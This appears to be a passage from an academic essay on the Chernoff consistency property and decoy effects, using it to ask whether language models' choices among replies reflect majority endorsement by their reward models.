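A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others on the menu, but not clearly worse than the rest. Joel Huber and colleagues showed in 1982 that adding a decoy can make people more likely to choose the option that clearly beats it. Researchers have since found this *attraction effect* in primates, frogs and amoeba-like organisms, though some attempts to replicate it in people have failed. The effect violates regularity whenever the favoured option's share of choices rises.

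*Instructed to Bias* (2023) applied Huber's design to language models trained to follow instructions. The models chose between two comparable brands, either on their own or with a decoy as a third option. The paper defines the decoy effect as a tendency to choose the first brand from the pair but prefer the second when the decoy is present. This violates the Chernoff property if we treat what a model tends to choose as its choice.

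The clearest test of regularity comes from Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter and hire one of two candidates, and then added a third. For a nursing job, the candidates had the following experience:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 years | 6 years |
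| Second | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

Valkanova and Yordanov told the models in the prompt that the two skills were equally important. The decoy was worse than the first candidate in both, but had more patient-care experience than the second. They repeated the test for six occupations, with the candidates in every order. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and collected 600 answers per menu from GPT-4, more than the 390 needed to detect a ten-point change.

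The researchers measured the attraction effect as the increase in the first candidate's probability when the decoy joined the menu, so every increase violates regularity. The probability that GPT-3.5 chose the first candidate rose for all six occupations. For GPT-4 it rose significantly for five of the six, and by more on average. For the sixth, mechanical engineer, the effect appeared when the researchers gave the decoy the same degree as the candidate it favoured. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. When the decoy was worse than the second candidate instead of the first, the second candidate's probability rose, and a decoy that was worse than both had little influence. If each answer were the top available candidate in a ranking drawn at random from a fixed ensemble, adding a decoy could not produce these increases.

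Valkanova and Yordanov also tried decoys that were better than one or both of the other candidates but could not take the job because they had no work permit. These also shifted the models' choices, though less consistently, so the models chose differently from the same set of available candidates. The Chernoff property does not cover such cases because it assumes that choices depend only on what is available. A tester can therefore change the result by describing unavailable options in the prompt.

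GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, but some newer evidence suggests that decoys affect language models outside simple text prompts. According to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), Bösch found in 2025 that decoys systematically influenced which products language-model agents chose when using graphical interfaces.

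## What a pass or a violation shows

Suppose a system passes the Chernoff test on every menu. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The system's choices have the Chernoff property.
2. So a majority of some ensemble endorses them.
3. So the values we care about endorse them.

If a model's choices satisfy the Chernoff property, they have majority support in some ensemble. This holds for arbitrary voters by the theorem of Alcantud and colleagues, and for voters who rank the options if we allow ties and, for systems that sometimes choose nothing, cut-offs. It doesn't follow that the choices reflect the values we care about, because those values may belong to a different ensemble.

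### Some ensemble and the developers' ensemble

Suppose a developer has three reward models, which all rank short above full above referral. The system always picks the reply they rank lowest, so it picks the referral when it is available and otherwise picks full over short. It passes the test because its choices follow a single ranking, the reverse of the developer's. Three reward models with that reversed ranking would all rank the system's choice first on every menu, but none of the developer's own reward models does so on any menu with more than one reply.

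Kalai and colleagues raise a similar worry about explaining choices by a single ranking. They expect an observer who knows nothing about the context to find the explanation persuasive, but to become sceptical on learning that the ranking minimises the chooser's well-being. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) distinguishes the rationality of someone's goals from structural rationality, which is whether their choices are coherent given those goals. The Chernoff property concerns only this coherence. A person who would torture more animals for no further benefit arguably has irrational goals, but their choices could still be perfectly coherent.

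Testing more menus would not help, because whether a rule has the property depends only on which options it chooses from which menus, not on what the options are. If we swap the names of the most helpful and the most harmful reply throughout a table of choices, the new table passes exactly when the old one did. The same is true of the expansion condition, path independence and the weak axiom.

A developer who has the reward models can count their endorsements directly. With three models and ten replies, 30 scores determine the endorsements on all 1,013 menus of two or more replies. If the system's choices match the majority on every menu, they must have the Chernoff property, so testing for it separately is unnecessary. If they do not match on some menu, the mismatch remains even if the choices pass the test.

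### When nobody can count the votes

The test is more useful to an outsider who cannot see the reward models. If a developer claims that the system chooses exactly what a majority of its reward models endorse, a genuine violation refutes the claim, whatever the reward models are. A pass does not confirm the claim, because a system that does the opposite of what its reward models favour can also pass.

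A pass can also save work when votes are hard to collect. Suppose we want to know whether a panel of 101 doctors, each with a fixed ranking, would support a system's picks from ten replies. We test the system on every menu, which takes little effort, and it passes with one pick per menu. We then ask each doctor which of the ten replies is best. If more than half name the system's pick, they also support it on every smaller menu that contains it. Because the system passed, it makes the same pick from all of those menus. One question per doctor therefore covers 512 of the 1,023 non-empty menus, including the full one. If we remove that reply and ask about the remaining nine, a majority for the system's next pick covers another 256 menus, and a third question can cover 128 more. The doctors' answers provide the evidence of majority support, and the pass lets us extend it to menus we never showed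 them.

Knowing the size of a hidden ensemble can make the test stricter. Suppose a developer discloses that there are exactly two reward models, so a majority means both. If the system always chooses something, the two models can never rank a pair of replies in opposite orders, because neither reply would then get both votes. One model can therefore at most break the other's ties, and together they act like a single ranking. The system's choices must then satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which leaves 13 decisive rules for three replies instead of 49.

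### How surprising a pass is

We can count how many choice rules have the property by taking one option at a time. With three replies, the short reply is on four menus. A rule may accept or reject it on each, which gives 16 patterns. The Chernoff property allows only the six in which short stays accepted when other replies leave the menu:

- never accept short;
- accept it only when it is alone;
- accept it alone or against full;
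- accept it alone or against the referral;
- accept it alone or against either one, but not against both together;
- always accept it.

If a rule may choose any number of options or none, the pattern for one option places no restriction on the patterns for the others. There are therefore 16³ = 4,096 rules for three options, of which 6³ = 216 have the property. The same method works for larger sets:

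| Options | Patterns allowed for each option | Rules with the property | All rules | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 of 16 | 216 | 4,096 | 1 in 19 |
| 4 | 20 of 256 | 160,000 | 4.29 billion | 1 in 27,000 |
| 5 | 168 of 65,536 | 134 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 in 9 trillion |

These shares make a pass look more surprising than it is for a system that always answers. Of the 189 decisive rules for three replies, 49 have the property, about one in four. If the system picks exactly one reply from each menu, the share is also one in four for three replies, and one in 864 for four.

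A more serious limitation is that the counts compare the system only with one that picks at random. Many systems that nobody would want always pass, such as one that picks the shortest reply or the first in alphabetical order. Suppose that before testing a system on four replies, we think there is a 50% chance that it follows the developer's ranking, a 10% chance that it follows the reverse and a 40% chance that it picks at random. After a pass, the chance that it picks at random falls below 0.1%. The chance that it follows the developer's ranking rises to 83% and the chance that it follows the reverse rises to 17%, so the developer's ranking is still five times as likely as its reverse.

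Noise in a system's choices does not always lower its rationality score. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider a chooser who picks the best option except when they slip and pick at random. On their index of rationality, which covers more than the Chernoff property, more frequent slips lower the score at first but eventually raise it, because the choices come to resemble those of someone indifferent between all the options.

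### What a violation rules out

A violation is stronger evidence than a pass because it rules out every ensemble at every share of support. This holds only if the same ensemble applies to both menus, the options that appear on both are really the same, and the system rejects the option when choosing from the smaller menu rather than picking another that it ranks equally.

If we see only one pick per menu, ties can produce an apparent violation. Suppose a system picks short from the whole menu, but full from the menu of short and full. If both picks had majority support, more than half of the reward models gave short the top score on the whole menu, and so also on the smaller one. More than half also gave full the top score on the smaller menu. At least one reward model must then have scored short and full equally. So if the reward models never give equal scores, at least one of the two picks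 lacked majority support.

The violation does not show which of the two picks was wrong. Perhaps short never had a majority and the system was wrong to pick it from the whole menu, or perhaps it had one and the system was wrong to drop it. The number of violations also does not show how often the system went wrong, though Alcantud and colleagues mention that Ambrus and Rozen use it to measure how irrational behaviour is. Suppose a system follows a strict ranking of ten replies on every menu except the full one, from which it picks its second favourite. If we compare the full menu with each of the nine menus that leave out one unpicked reply, eight of the nine checks fail because of a single wrong pick.

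### Sen's objection

Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that the idea of judging choices by their internal consistency is confused, because we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

In Sen's best-known example, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. In symbols:

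c({nothing, apple}) = {nothing}, c({nothing, apple, second apple}) = {apple}.

This violates the Chernoff property, but the guest isn't odd. Another of Sen's characters always takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy. This person takes the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small slice if the large one is gone.

The menu can also carry information. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) retells an example in which someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The person learns from the offer of cocaine what sort of host this is, and finds the tea less attractive as a result. Sen calls this the epistemic value of the menu. The diner who switches dishes on hearing about the frog's legs is an earlier example.

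Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that one cannot state the rule about the last apple without referring to the menu. By contrast, the guest's aim of avoiding cocaine users does not involve the menu, and the guest would also refuse the tea after learning about the host in some other way. The paper also describes a case, from work by Gaertner and Xu, in which someone objects to how the menu came about. A reader buys the government's newspaper when there are several to choose from. When the government bans all but its own paper and one other that mostly supports it, the reader protests by reading neither.

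A language model could have similar reasons for switching from the short answer to the full one when a referral becomes possible. It may have inferred from the option to refer that it is working for a medical service, whose users want more detail.

These examples show that a violation need not be irrational. Whether it rules out endorsement by a majority of a fixed ensemble depends on the reward models' inputs. If the inputs are only the user's question and the reply, each reward model gives the short answer the same score on both menus, so the violation rules out majority endorsement even if there were sensible reasons for the choices. If the inputs also include a prompt that lists the available replies, the short answer's score can change with the menu, and a majority may have endorsed both choices.

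### Redescribing the options

The standard reply to Sen is that the options in these examples differ between the two menus. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and the violation disappears once we describe the options properly.

Bossert and Suzumura keep the original descriptions and get the same result by adding a list of forbidden choices, each pairing a menu with an option that a norm forbids people to choose from it. The chosen options then only have to be best among those the norm permits. Taking the last apple is forbidden, so the guest can only take nothing, and doing so reveals no preference against apples. They conclude that the theory of rational choice and Sen's criticism can coexist.

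Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms. For example, a guest who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last mango, but would leave the last pear. They propose a more general method that specifies, for each option, which menus make no relevant difference to choosing it. The option counts as the same on those menus and as a different option on the others. They prove that redescribing options in this way can turn a violation into a pass, but never the reverse.

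How much the test can still detect depends on how finely we divide the options. For three replies, where a rule may choose any number of them or none:

| What makes two options the same | Rules that pass, out of 4,096 |
|---|---|
| Same reply | 216 |
| Same reply, and a referral is available both times or neither time | 486 |
| Same reply from the same menu | 4,096 |

In the middle row, we treat short as one option on the two menus that include a referral and as another on the two that do not, and we do the same for full. The property allows three patterns on each pair of menus, so short and full have nine patterns each. The referral still has six, which gives 9 × 9 × 6 = 486. The language model that switches to the full answer when a referral becomes possible now passes, but most rules still fail. In the last row, no option appears on more than one menu, so no menu contains another and a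 violation is logically impossible.

If we can always count an option as a different one when the alternatives change, no preferences can ever be inconsistent. The philosopher John Broome calls this the emptiness problem. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains it with Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice says that staying at home is cowardly if the alternative is mountaineering, but not if the alternative is Rome. If we count these as two different options, the cycle disappears.

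Broome proposes two possible limits. We could treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between the two outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference. Either way, we have to judge which preferences are reasonable, and we cannot do that by checking consistency alone. James Dreier would instead use hypothetical choices to test whether Maurice cares about the distinction. Mamou replies that such choices may be evidence of what someone cares about, but that preferences can be reasonable without passing Dreier's test. Mamou argues that decision theory assumes the options are already described correctly, so we need a separate theory to determine which descriptions are correct.

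Sen also rejected redescription as a way to save consistency conditions. Jullien (2013), in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, quotes him as calling it "quite hopeless" for comparing choices across menus if an option's description changes whenever the menu does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think redescription even supports Sen's argument, because we can redescribe the apple sensibly only if we already know that the guest cares about manners. Hudík, the most sceptical, concludes in *When x Becomes xү* that choices alone can never refute the hypothesis that someone is maximising something, because whether two options are the same depends on how the chooser sees them.

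More moderately, Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat a violation as evidence that at least one of two assumptions is false. The first is that we have described the options as the chooser sees them, and the second is that the choices are coherent under that description. We cannot tell from the choices which assumption is false.

Further tests can help to decide whether an explanation for a switch is right. Suppose a language model switches to the full answer because the referral suggests a medical service. If we mention the service in the prompt for both menus, the switch should disappear. If it remains, the explanation is wrong. We can't do the same for the last apple, because the norm itself refers to the menu, but we can test the norm in other ways. Adding a second apple should free the guest to take one, while adding a pear should not. To keep the test from becoming empty, testers can decide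 in advance which differences between menus count. When testing for majority support, they can base this decision on the input the reward models receive.

### Separating the remaining explanations

If a decisive system passes, further conditions can exclude some explanations of its choices. The expansion condition tests whether a single relation could have produced them. Path independence tests whether they could have come from an ensemble of rankings in which one supporter is enough. Neither condition implies the other, as the 49 decisive rules for three replies show:

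| Expansion condition | Path independence | Rules | What we can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 19 | neither explanation |
| holds | fails | 6 | one-supporter endorsement by rankings |
| fails | holds | 3 | a single relation |
| fails | fails | 21 | both |

Of the 19 rules that satisfy both conditions, 13 also satisfy the weak axiom, so a single reward model could account for each of them. The other six require at least two. Under one of these six, a system chooses short over full, accepts both replies in each of the other two pairs, and accepts short and the referral from the whole menu. No single ranking fits these choices, because a ranking that tied the referral with both short and full would also tie short with full.

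The three-reply rule from the earlier sections is one of the 21 that fail both conditions, although a majority of three reward models can produce it if one of them gives two replies the same score.

If a system may also choose nothing, the expansion condition still tests for a single relation, provided that the relation may let an option rule itself out or two options rule each other out. Of the six patterns listed above for short, the condition excludes only the one in which the rule accepts short against full and against the referral, but not against both together. With five patterns left for each of the three options, 5³ = 125 of the 216 rules meet the condition.

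We can draw all these distinctions only if we know every reply that the system would accept from each menu. If a system always gives exactly one reply and we treat the others as rejected, the Chernoff property ensures that its choices follow a strict ranking. The choices therefore also satisfy the expansion condition, path independence and the weak axiom, so testing for these separately adds nothing.
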